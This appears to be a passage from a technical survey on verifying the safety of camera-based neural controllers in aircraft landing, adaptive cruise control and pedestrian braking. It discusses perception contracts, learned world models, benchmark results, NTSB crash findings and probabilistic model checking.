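The joint limit makes a large difference, but the method still isn't precise enough for landing. At the strictest setting, which still permits 2 m of error along one axis, the proof succeeds for about a tenth of the images, although testing finds no fault in most of them. Objects that cover part of the aircraft make the proof harder, and with four of them it succeeds for only about half of the images even at the most lenient setting. The network also takes images of just 64 × 64 pixels.

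Unlike ordinary robustness proofs, this one measures errors from the keypoints' true positions, so it cannot certify an estimate that is consistently wrong. It still covers only blends of a labelled photograph with altered versions of it. A blend can show a half-transparent vehicle, but not the same vehicle a metre further to the left. The changes in lighting are also slight, at most 2 of 255 brightness levels or 1% of contrast, which is far less than a passing cloud causes.

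### Learned substitutes for the camera

When nobody can write the camera's formula by hand, engineers can collect images with known states and train a neural network, called a generator, to produce an image for any state. They then connect the generator to the controller and verify the closed loop, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry did with their calculated camera model.

The first generators used for this purpose were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN takes random numbers as well as the state, to produce varied images. These numbers have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot say which values correspond to dusk or rain and has to allow a wide range. The verifier must cover many images that the real camera would never record, and the reachable sets grow too large to prove the landing safe.

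Geng and colleagues remove the random numbers, so their deterministic world model generates exactly one image for each state. During training, they cover small patches of each image, record how much the controller's command changes, and penalise errors more heavily in the patches that change it most. They add a second penalty when the controller's command for the generated image differs from its command for the real one. On a simulated braking task and three standard control tasks, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

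Because the model generates only one image for each pose, it cannot represent variation in appearance, such as the difference between a runway at noon and at dusk. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* restores this variation but ties it to physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can state the conditions a proof covers as a range for each quantity. The verifier lets these quantities change freely from one step to the next, so the proof also has to cover faster changes in lighting than occur on a real approach.

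In a simulated emergency-braking task with a GAN as the camera, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the starting states undecided. The new procedure classified all of them as either safe or possibly unsafe. With the new world model, it also classified over 80% of the starting states in the colour version of the task, which nobody had verified before. That model was more accurate than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. The study also tested image quality on a taxiing aircraft, but neither world model has yet been used to verify a landing.

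The main objection to all of these generators is that the proof covers only the images they can produce. If the training data contained no wet runways, the generator will not produce one, and the verifier will report that the system is safe without checking that case. Comparing generated images with real ones held back from training would not reveal the gap if the real images came from the same conditions as the training data. An engineer could measure how much the controller's commands differ between real and generated images and add a bound on this difference to the proof as a disturbance. But that bound would also be estimated from samples, so it would have the same difficulties as a measured contract.

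A hand-written camera model has the same limitation, since two white lines on a black background look little like a real runway. But anyone who reads its formula can see that it leaves out glare, tyre marks and snow, whereas a learned generator may omit something without anyone noticing.

### What each approach proves

| Approach | What it proves | What it assumes | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
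| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | The modelled aircraft avoids an unsafe region | Two visible runway edges, no noise, simple flight model | 16 × 16 pixels, 76 s per cube of states |
| Ladner and colleagues | The true pose lies in the computed set | Known, fully visible target with intact edges, limited noise | 640 × 480 pixels, 2 to 3 s per image |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | A trained estimator's error has a fixed limit | As above, plus a limit on how fast the image changes | 640 × 480 pixels, 5.8 million poses |
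| *From Decoupled to Coupled* | Keypoints stay within a joint limit | Real images are blends of the given examples | 64 × 64 pixels, 23 keypoints |
| Geng and colleagues | The closed loop is safe with generated images | The generator matches the camera, with one image per state | Four simulated tasks |
| *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* | The same, over a range of conditions | The generator matches the camera in those conditions | Over 80% of states in a colour braking task |

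The certified pose limits could supply the missing part of the landing proof by Li and colleagues. A guaranteed limit on the estimator's error is a perception contract that the estimator has been proved to meet, so the reachable-set calculation could use it directly. Engineers would no longer have to sample the estimator's errors, but they would have to measure how often real images meet the assumptions behind the limit. They could do this by counting noisy pixels, for example, which is simpler than measuring pose error. Accuracy is the obstacle for now, because an aircraft that might be 200 m from its estimated position cannot be shown to stay inside a corridor a few metres wide.

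## Verifying the estimated gap in adaptive cruise control

A cruise controller needs the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks. Proofs based on known runway markings do not carry over to vehicles, which vary too much in shape. Researchers have made more progress on the easier problem of proving that the controller is safe if both values are exact.

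### How a car measures the gap

Radar measures both the distance to an object and the closing speed. It gets the distance from the time a radio wave takes to return, and the speed directly from the Doppler effect, which slightly raises the frequency of the echo from an approaching object. Radar is weaker on direction, so the echoes alone may not show whether an object is in the car's lane, beside the road or above it. A camera can find the object's sideways position and recognise it as a vehicle, but it has to infer the distance. Many cars combine the two, for instance by taking the lane from the camera and the distance and speed from the radar. This works only if the computer matches each echo to the right vehicle in the image.

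A single camera offers two main clues to distance. One is the vehicle's apparent width, as in the earlier pinhole calculation. The other is where its tyres meet the road. If the camera is at height H above a flat road and the tyres touch the road y pixels below the horizon, then

d = fH/y

With f = 1000 pixels and a camera 1.3 m up, the tyres of a car 45 m ahead appear 29 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by 1.6 m. This method works for vehicles of any width, but the computer has to know where the horizon is. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking and the computer does not correct for it, the tyres appear 9 pixels higher and the estimate rises from 45 m to about 64 m.

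A network can supply the inputs to such formulas by drawing a box around the vehicle. It can also be trained on images labelled with lidar measurements to output the distance directly. With the direct method, it is hard to know which visual cues the network uses, and so in which situations they will produce a wrong distance.

Closing speed is harder to get from a camera, because a false jump of 2 m in the estimated gap between images 0.1 s apart looks like a speed of 20 m/s. Engineers therefore filter the estimates. The alpha-beta filter is a simple choice that stores a gap and the speed at which it is changing. For each new image, it predicts the gap from these two values and subtracts the prediction from the measured gap to get r. It then adds αr to the stored gap and βr/Δt to the stored speed, where Δt is the time between images. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.02, a jump of 2 m changes the stored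 speed by only 0.4 m/s.

The drawback is that this filter's estimate of the closing speed lags behind the true value. Suppose the leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower holds its speed. After one second the true closing speed is 8 m/s, but the filter gives 1.9 m/s, even if every distance measurement is perfect. Its estimate reaches 2 m/s almost 0.8 s after the true closing speed does. In the two-car example with a minimum safe gap of 33.75 m, each 0.1 s of delay used up 3 m of the error budget.

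Dividing the width of the vehicle's image by its rate of growth gives the time to collision at the current closing speed, without requiring the vehicle's real width. If the image grows from 40 to 41 pixels in half a second, the collision is about 20 s away. But a growth of one pixel is no larger than a typical measurement error, so this method also needs several images.

### Proofs that assume an exact gap

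Papers on verifying neural cruise controllers usually verify only a small network that takes the gap and the speeds as numbers and returns an acceleration. Their proofs assume that these numbers are correct, so they don't cover how the gap is estimated.

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) give the standard example in *NNV*. They trained a controller with five layers of 20 neurons for a car with radar. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel, or about 52 m at 30 m/s. They divided the lead car's starting speed, from 24 to 30 m/s, into six bands. With a linear model of the cars, the system was safe in the three fastest bands and unsafe in the other three. When they added a small friction term, which made the model nonlinear, the system was unsafe in all six. "Unsafe" here means that the gap fell below the required distance,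 which is still far from a collision.

Tran and colleagues found this surprising and attributed it to training the network on the linear model. But in their equations, friction slows a car travelling at 30 m/s by only about 0.045 m/s². Such a small change can invalidate the safety proof only if the linear system was safe by a very small margin, or if the two models also differed in some other way.

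The example is now a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that all four tools in the latest round proved the benchmark safe, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. They call the overall results essentially unchanged from 2025. The system went from unsafe to safe mainly because the scenario became much easier. The last row of the table is calculated from the benchmark's equations for the least favourable starting values, using the fastest band for 2020.

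| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's braking command | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Starting gap | 59 to 62 m | 79 to 100 m |
| Leader's starting speed | 24 to 30 m/s | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Follower's starting speed | 30 to 30.5 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Result with friction | Unsafe in all six bands | Safe |
| Gap after 5 s if the follower never brakes | About 0 m | About 67 m |

In the 2026 version, a follower that ignored the leader and held its speed would still be well over the required 52 m behind it when the test ended. The proof therefore shows little more than that the network does not speed up at the wrong moment. The benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but passing it is weak evidence that neural cruise control is safe. The competition's networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons each, whereas even compact image detectors have millions of weights.

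A five-second proof leaves the rest of the journey open. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving statements about programs that control physical systems. The proof rests on one condition, where p is the gap, v the closing speed and B the strongest possible braking:

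p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B)

The condition means that full braking can still bring the closing speed to zero before the cars touch. The researchers define an envelope, the set of accelerations the controller may choose in each state. Full braking is always allowed, and any other acceleration is allowed only if the condition will still hold at the next decision, at most 0.1 s later. If the condition holds at the start and every choice stays within the envelope, the condition holds after every step, however long the trip. The verifier then has to check that the network's output lies within the envelope for every state that meets the condition. This check involves only the network, so it avoids the approximation errors that build up when a verifier tracks the cars' motion from step to step.

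The check found that a network with four layers of 64 neurons chose an unsafe acceleration for about 3% of inputs. Some of these choices led to a crash in simulation. Teuber and colleagues trained the network further, starting more of the practice runs in the regions where it had chosen unsafely. After two rounds, it chose unsafe accelerations only at gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller could brake instead. Verifying the retrained network took about two minutes. They also tried four tools that, unlike this check, track the motion. Only one proved anything about this network, and it showed safety for 0.1 s from 0.009% of the states.

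The result has two limits besides its assumption of exact inputs. The proof assumes that the lead car drives at constant speed forever, so it doesn't cover the sudden braking in the competition benchmark. The researchers also set the braking deceleration B to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, and a closing speed of 30 m/s requires a gap of only 4.5 m. With real brakes, at 8 m/s², the required gap is 56 m. The method works for any value of B, but the certificate for this network does not apply to a real car.

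Neither line of work covers an error in the estimated gap. If engineers have a proven limit on how much the network overestimates the gap, they can account for the error simply by subtracting that limit from every estimate before the controller receives it. This works because an acceleration that is safe at a short gap is also safe at a longer one. The car then always drives as if visibility were at its worst.

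### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues let the correction vary with the estimate. A perception contract M gives the permitted estimates for each true state, which is no use on the road, where the true state is unknown. They turn it round and ask which true states could have produced the estimate y. This set is the preimage of the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

Suppose a contract allows estimates in fog to range from 5 m below the true gap to 15 m above it. An estimate of 45 m could then come from any true gap between 30 and 50 m. The controller acts as though the gap were 30 m, the riskiest value in that range.

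The safety proof needs a risk score under which any command that keeps a state safe also keeps every less risky state safe. If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is in the preimage. The state the computer chooses is then at least as risky as the true one, so a command that is safe for the chosen state is also safe for the true one.

This property is plausible for the gap, since braking hard enough for 30 m is also enough for 50 m. It is doubtful for steering, because a command that keeps a car at the left edge of its lane from leaving it may push a car near the right edge out, even if the second car started slightly closer to the centre. The argument works only if all the states in the preimage call for steering in the same direction. Miao and colleagues use one score for gap, lane position and heading together, and chose its weights by trial to satisfy the property.

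They also estimate the preimage from data instead of computing it from a proven contract. They drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather, collected 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, and trained a Bayesian neural network on them. Each weight in this network is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, so running it repeatedly on the same estimate gives a spread of possible true states, which serves as the preimage. On data held back from training, the spread contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

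The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With the real networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and in the other 45 the car either hit the lead car or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe and kept the original nine safe. The researchers picked the five bad kinds of weather because they were extreme, so the failure and recovery rates are not estimates for ordinary roads.

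Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, meaning that at some point in each run the true state lay outside the learned preimage and the proof no longer applied. This is probably only part of the explanation, because if about 9% of estimates have this fault, most of the 33 successful runs must have contained some too. The steering controller also seems to have mattered. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with pure pursuit, a controller that steers towards a point further along the lane, three with a second controller, and none with the third. All three used the same program for speed and braking, so many of the failures were probably lane departures rather than collisions. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the estimated gap than it appears from its totals.

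The corrected car took 2.8% longer on average to finish the 33 recovered scenarios than a car with perfect perception. The delay was about as large in clear weather as in fog, between 1% and 5% in both. This is a small delay, but its similarity across conditions suggests that the correction adds a fairly constant amount of caution instead of responding closely to the weather. Completion time is a crude measure, since a car can brake sharply for no reason and still lose only a second or two.

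The vehicle detector, YOLOv8n, is the smallest version of a 2023 model, and the lane detector, LaneNet, dates from 2018. Newer networks would probably fail in fewer of the 45 scenarios. The correction treats the network as a black box, so engineers could apply it to a newer network after collecting new data. The car carried a simulated depth camera, which measures distance at each pixel, so the detector only had to find the vehicle in the image. The study does not cover the errors that arise when distance is estimated from a single ordinary camera.

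Vehicles that the detector misses completely are harder for the method to handle. If the detector sometimes misses an unlit car at night, an output of "no vehicle ahead" could mean an empty road or a stopped car 30 m away. A controller that assumed the riskier case would brake on every empty road at night.

### Stationary vehicles

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated two fatal crashes of this kind (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that was stationary in the middle lane of a motorway. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph. The two crashes killed three people.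 The recorded data show no braking or steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

In both cases the vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. This is a bad case for any cruise controller, because a safe gap to the leader may be too short to stop in if the leader moves aside and the next vehicle is stationary. At 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s), a car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 110 m to stop. Suppose the leader swerves 40 m before the obstacle and the follower is 50 m behind the leader. The follower then has 90 m left and hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s, even if its perception is perfect from that moment on. The proofs described above do not cover this case, because they assume a single leader throughout.

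In this example, braking would still have more than halved the impact speed, so perception matters even when it cannot prevent the crash. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was likely beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems. It also found that in the Philadelphia crash, these systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe if the car had been travelling at the posted limit of 45 mph. With the same reaction time and braking as above, a car needs about 44 m to stop from 45 mph and 104 m from 72.4 mph.

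Stationary vehicles are difficult for radar for a different reason. Bridges, signs and barriers also return stationary echoes, and a car that braked for all of them would be undrivable. Designers have therefore often made systems ignore stationary echoes unless a camera confirms a vehicle. At 110 m, a car 1.8 m wide spans only 16 pixels in the camera of the earlier examples, and at night its lights may be most of what is visible. According to Newsday, a driver who avoided the Honda in San Antonio told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working. A photograph in the NTSB report shows a hazard light lit after the crash, so it is unclear what a camera could have seen.

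### Cut-ins, unusual vehicles and false braking

When a car cuts in from the next lane, the gap can suddenly fall below the safe value. The camera may also see only part of the car at first. A car 15 m ahead should span 120 pixels, but if only half its width is in view and the computer treats that as the full width, the width formula gives 30 m. The speed filter also has no earlier measurements of the car, so its estimate of the closing speed is unreliable for about the first second.

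Unusual vehicles cause a similar error. If the computer assumes a width of 1.8 m, a motorcycle 0.8 m wide at 20 m appears to be 45 m away, and a lorry 2.5 m wide at 45 m appears to be 32 m away. The first error could cause a collision, and the second makes the car brake unnecessarily. Measuring from the tyres avoids both errors, but a load that sticks out behind the rear axle is still dangerous because it is closer than the tyres. A network can learn the typical size of each kind of vehicle if it recognises the kind and its training data contained enough examples.

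Controllers usually guard against false braking by waiting for confirmation. Suppose a detector reports a nonexistent vehicle in one image out of a thousand. At ten images a second, this happens every 100 seconds on average. If the controller brakes only after three such reports in a row, and the errors are independent, it brakes falsely about once in three years of continuous driving. But a shadow or a picture on the back of a lorry looks much the same in all three images, so the real benefit is far smaller. Waiting for the third image also delays braking by 0.2 s in every genuine emergency, and a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time.

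An attacker could also deliberately alter what the sensors receive, to hide a vehicle or make one appear. Error rates measured on ordinary roads do not limit the effect of such an attack, because the attacker looks for inputs on which the network fails.

### A driver who is meant to supervise

In systems like BlueCruise, the driver is supposed to catch whatever the car misses. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that Ford has repeatedly said that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and that its systems do not replace the driver's attention. The NTSB found that the driver in the San Antonio crash was distracted by the infotainment screen and relied too much on the automation. It found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance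 on the system and misuse of it.

The cars' driver-monitoring camera was a weak safeguard. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. The system also did not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone or other object held in the same line of sight. The NTSB also lists as a deficiency that Ford let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking. The board has asked for better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards. A recently issued US vehicle standard covers the type of scenario in both crashes.

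These findings matter for any calculation that counts the driver as a second layer of protection, because the driver's misses are not independent of the car's. Darkness makes a stopped car harder to see for both the camera and the driver, and a system that works well for months gives the driver less reason to keep watching. If the car and the driver each missed one stationary vehicle in a thousand, multiplying the two rates would therefore underestimate how often both miss the same vehicle, at one in a million.

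## Computing the probability that a car stops for a pedestrian

If the driver is not watching, a pedestrian in the road depends on the car to detect them and brake. The car may hit them because its network failed to detect them, or because no car could have stopped in the distance available. Engineers have to separate these two causes before they can calculate how much a given detection rate improves the probability that the car stops.

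### What braking can achieve

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m per second. If its brakes act after a delay of 0.3 s and slow it at 8 m/s², it travels 4.2 m before braking and another 12 m while braking, so it needs about 16.2 m to stop. If a person steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, even a car with a perfect network hits them at about 36 km/h.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed if the person appears at 10 m |
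|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.8 m | None, the car stops |
| 40 km/h | 11.0 m | 15 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 16.2 m | 36 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 22.4 m | 51 km/h |

If the person is visible from 20 m instead, a car at 50 km/h can stop with 3.8 m to spare. At ten images a second it travels 1.4 m between images, so the network can miss the person in two images and the car will still stop in time. A third miss leads to a collision at about 9 km/h. This collision is a perception failure, because a perfect network would have prevented it.

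The car cannot stop within 10 m, so it would hit the person at that distance even if the network detected them immediately, but missing them in three images would raise the impact speed from 36 to 46 km/h. A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without the distances at which people appeared, since a tester can make any detector look bad by having people step out at 10 m.

### From detection rates to a chance of collision

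A perception contract is of little use for a detector that sometimes misses a person completely. A contract that always permits the output "nobody there" cannot guarantee safety, and the detector will violate a stricter contract. Păsăreanu notes in the scenario-based study that contracts cannot quantify safety when the network fails to meet them.

Probabilistic verification allows for the network sometimes missing a pedestrian and computes how often this leads to a collision. Engineers replace the camera and network with a table that gives the probability that the network detects the pedestrian at each distance. They combine the table with the controller and the physics of braking to get a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the present state. Each state consists of the car's distance from the pedestrian and its speed. A model checker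 such as PRISM or Storm then computes the total probability of all sequences of states that end in a collision.

In a simple example, a network detects a person in 50% of images at 35 m, 62% at 30 m, 73% at 25 m and 82% at 20 m. The car travels at 50 km/h, takes one image at each distance and brakes fully after the first detection. It hits the person only if the network misses them in all four images. The probability of this is 0.50 × 0.38 × 0.27 × 0.18, or about 0.9%. Real controllers need a model checker because many more sequences of events are possible. For example, if a car brakes lightly after a detection and releases the brakes after a miss, its speed at the next distance depends on whether the network detected the person, and that speed affects how many more images it takes.

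*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) takes the probabilities from a confusion matrix, which records how often a network reports each class of object for each true class. The car drives along a row of 65 cells, and a pedestrian may be standing on the pavement beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop in that cell otherwise. It must never stop in an earlier cell. At each step the network reports a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and the car can change its speed by one cell per step.

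In one of the example matrices, the network labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as another object twice and as nothing three times. A car that starts at ten cells per step has to slow down at every step to stop in time. For the first nine images either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, because both make the car slow down, but the last label has to be correct. The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or 8.9%. (The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.)

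Badithela and colleagues also varied how readily the network reports a pedestrian. A more sensitive network made the car more likely to stop for a real pedestrian, but more likely to stop when nothing was there. No setting was best for both requirements, so the engineer has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the same construction for the taxiing aircraft, with a confusion matrix measured on Boeing's network. PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 s. The model's size depends on the number of different outputs the network can give, not on its number of weights, so the method works for networks of any size.

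A matrix can reveal little about rare mistakes. In the same study, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left received the label "right", so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. If the images are independent, the earlier calculation for tests without failures shows only that the mistake occurs in less than about 0.14% of such images. The researchers also computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but left out all transitions that never occurred in the data. Even then, the computation could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

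A single matrix for all distances is too crude for a car, because a network detects near pedestrians more easily than far ones. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) therefore built a separate matrix for every 10 m of distance. They ran the detector YOLOv3 on 85 recorded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. YOLOv3 detected only 31 of the 152 labelled pedestrians within 10 m of the car.

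They also counted misses by image instead of by person, because a car has to stop for a group of people whether it detects one of them or all of them. The detector found at least one pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained any within 10 m. Even at the lowest top speed, the car had only about a 20% probability of meeting all its requirements. Badithela and colleagues attribute this to a detector trained on a different dataset, a single camera and the lack of tracking, which would carry a detection over from one image to the next. With randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 when the network detected more than 99% of pedestrians.

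### Bounds on the detection rate at each distance

Both car studies enter the measured detection rates into the model as though they were exact. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, identify two errors in this. The rates come from a limited number of images, and each is an average over a range of distances, so the rate at the far end of the range may be lower. They correct for both in three steps:

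1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, dividing the permitted risk of a wrong interval equally among the bins.
3. Fit a logistic model, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the data from all distances. Measure how much the curve changes across each bin, and extend that bin's interval by this amount at both ends.

The researchers first tested the method on a synthetic detector, whose true detection rate at a distance of d metres is

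p(d) = 1/(1 + e^(0.1(d − 35)))

This gives 50% at 35 m, about 18% at 50 m and 82% at 20 m, and the rates in the four-image example come from it. Choosing the bin width involves a compromise. The table shows the effect of the width on a bin centred on 35 m if the engineer has 5,000 images spread evenly over 50 m, wants 95% confidence overall and observes a detection rate of exactly 50% in that bin.

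| Bin width | Images in the bin | Margin for limited data | Margin for change within the bin | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | ±4 points | ±24 points | 21% to 79% |
| 5 m | 500 | ±6 points | ±12 points | 31% to 69% |
| 2 m | 200 | ±11 points | ±5 points | 34% to 66% |
| 1 m | 100 | ±17 points | ±2 points | 31% to 69% |

The detection rate changes a lot within a wide bin, but a narrow bin contains too few images to estimate the rate precisely. More images would reduce only the margin added for limited data, so an engineer who has more should also use narrower bins.

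Replacing single probabilities with intervals turns the model into an interval Markov decision process. PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probability of a collision that the intervals allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this range contains the true probability, with the chosen confidence, if the true detection rate never changes more within a bin than the logistic curve does. They report that this condition largely held in their tests and leave its theoretical analysis to future work. The condition is doubtful wherever detection drops suddenly, such as at the edge of a headlight beam, because a smooth curve would spread the drop over many metres.

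In the tests, the car started 50 m from a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. At each time step, the controller applied no braking, light braking or full braking, and it did not brake when the detector missed the obstacle. Coming within 5 m counted as a collision. For the synthetic detector, the computed range contained the true probability at every bin width. Without the third step of the computation, the range contained the true probability only for very narrow bins.

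The more realistic test used the detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The researchers collected 181,000 images by driving towards it 500 times at 6 m/s, and built the model from these. They then ran the emergency braking system 500 times, and the car collided in 330 runs (66%), which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the true collision rate. The range from the full method contained this interval at every bin width. Without the third step, the range was again valid only for narrow bins. The range from the measured rates alone, as in the 2023 study by Badithela and colleagues, never contained the true rate.

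A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. To stop 5 m short of the obstacle, it has to start braking 30 m away, which leaves 20 m, or one second, for the detector to find the obstacle. If the simulated brakes were about that strong, perception failures rather than the limits of braking caused most of the 330 collisions. The collision rate is weak evidence about cars on sale, because a controller with any memory would not release the brakes every time the detector missed the obstacle in an image.

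The method's main drawback is that its ranges are wide, particularly with large bins. On the synthetic detector, adding only 70% of the third step's margin still gave a valid range, so some of the width is unnecessary. But an engineer who does not know the true detection curve cannot tell how much of the margin is safe to remove.

### When the network keeps missing the same person

All of these models assume that, at a given distance and speed, the network's chance of missing a pedestrian doesn't depend on whether it detected them in earlier images. If a network misses 10% of pedestrians and the car takes ten images before it has to brake, the chance of missing a person in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, under this assumption. If the network always misses the same people, perhaps because of dark clothing or an unusual posture, the chance is 10%, a billion times higher.

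Intermediate cases are also far from 10⁻¹⁰. Every row below describes a network that misses 10% of pedestrians on average.

| How the misses arise | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 0.00000001% |
| The network never detects 1% of people and misses the rest independently | 1% |
| After a miss, the next image is also a miss 90% of the time | 3.9% |
| The network always misses the same 10% of people | 10% |

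The intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues do not protect against this, because they bound the average miss rate at each distance, and that rate is the same in all four rows. In the four-image example, the chance of missing the person every time was 0.9%. With the same miss rates, it rises to 18% if everyone the network misses at 20 m was also missed at every greater distance.

The independence assumption can also account for nearly all of the apparent safety. Suppose a test has 500 approaches, with one image in each of four distance bins, and the network makes no misses. Treating each approach as one trial gives 95% confidence that the network misses a person throughout an approach less than 0.6% of the time. A Markov model built from the same images would bound the miss rate in each bin at about 0.9% and multiply the four bounds to get six in a billion. This bound is a million times lower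 because the model assumes that misses in different bins are independent.

The earlier warning against counting video frames as independent trials also applies to the measured rates. The 181,000 images from CARLA come from 500 runs, so a bin 5 m wide holds about 4,300 images, roughly nine from each run. The 95% margin of error on a detection rate near 50% is 1.5 percentage points if all the images are independent, but 4.4 points if the nine images from a run succeed or fail together.

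Independence between images needs to be checked on recorded approaches before it is assumed. In the Daedalean landing flights, errors took about 3 seconds to become uncorrelated. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 m in that time, more than twice the 19 m between the point where a person is first visible (35 m away) and the point where the car must brake (16 m away). If a pedestrian detector's errors stayed correlated for as long, all the images from those 19 m would provide little more information than a single image.

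One remedy is to include in the model's state whether the network missed the person in the previous image. The engineer then needs two miss rates for each distance, one after a detection and one after a miss, and can estimate them only from video.

Another approach is to build a separate model for each condition that lasts a whole run, as Păsăreanu did for the taxiing aircraft. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half of all runs take place in the dark, a single model with the average accuracy gives a chance of about 2 in a million of ten wrong headings in a row. Separate models give about 220 in a million, nearly all of it from runs in the dark. This approach accounts only for conditions that the engineer has identified and collected images for, and each model still treats errors within its condition as independent.

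The assumption that misses are independent affects requirements as well as predictions. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool called PACTI that works backwards from a minimum probability of safe behaviour to the confusion matrix the network must achieve. Suppose the car gets four images and may miss a person in all of them at most once in a million approaches. If misses are independent, the network may miss a person in 3.2% of images. If a person missed in one image is missed in all four, the permitted rate is one in a million. An engineer who specifies 3.2% when misses persist in this way could accept a network that misses people tens of thousands of times too often.

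### Which missed pedestrians count

Published detection rates are usually averages over a benchmark, and most of the people in a benchmark are in no danger from the car. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) examined how much this matters. They trained each of four architectures 11 times and evaluated the resulting 44 detectors on CityPersons, a set of labelled street scenes.

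The standard score on CityPersons is the detector's miss rate averaged over nine sensitivity settings, which range from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. It covers only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible according to their labelled boxes. This rule includes many distant people on pavements, and it can exclude someone directly in front of the car whose legs are hidden.

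Feifel and colleagues instead sorted the labelled people into five categories, using images in which every pixel carries a label for the object it belongs to:

- *Foreground*: clearly visible and within the car's braking distance (348 people).
- *Background*: clearly visible but further away (1,269 people).
- *Environmental occlusion*: partly hidden by an object such as a car or a sign, or cut off by the edge of the image (364 people).
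- *Crowd occlusion*: partly hidden by other people (438 people).
- *Ambiguous occlusion*: partly hidden by both (130 people).

The researchers divided false detections into three kinds. A scale error is centred on a real person but has the wrong size. A localisation error is close to a person but doesn't match them well enough. A ghost detection doesn't correspond to any person. They consider ghosts the most disruptive, because a car that brakes for either of the other two errors is still reacting to a real pedestrian.

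The table compares the standard score with the miss rate for foreground pedestrians when only ghosts count as false detections. Both are averages over the 11 training runs, and lower is better.

| Architecture | Standard miss rate | Rank | Foreground miss rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1 | 1.6% | 1 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2 | 2.8% | 4 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 3 | 2.2% | 3 |
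| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4 | 1.9% | 2 |

An engineer who could not use the best architecture and chose by the standard score would pick MDLA-UP-34, which misses the most people in front of the car. The evidence that it ranks last is fairly strong, because the 95% interval for its miss rate (2.5% to 3.1%) barely touches that of FPN-ResNet-50 (1.2% to 2.5%) and does not overlap the intervals of the other two architectures. The order of the two with the lowest miss rates is uncertain. All four architectures date from 2020 or earlier, so newer detectors probably miss fewer people, but the standard score could misrank them for the same reason.

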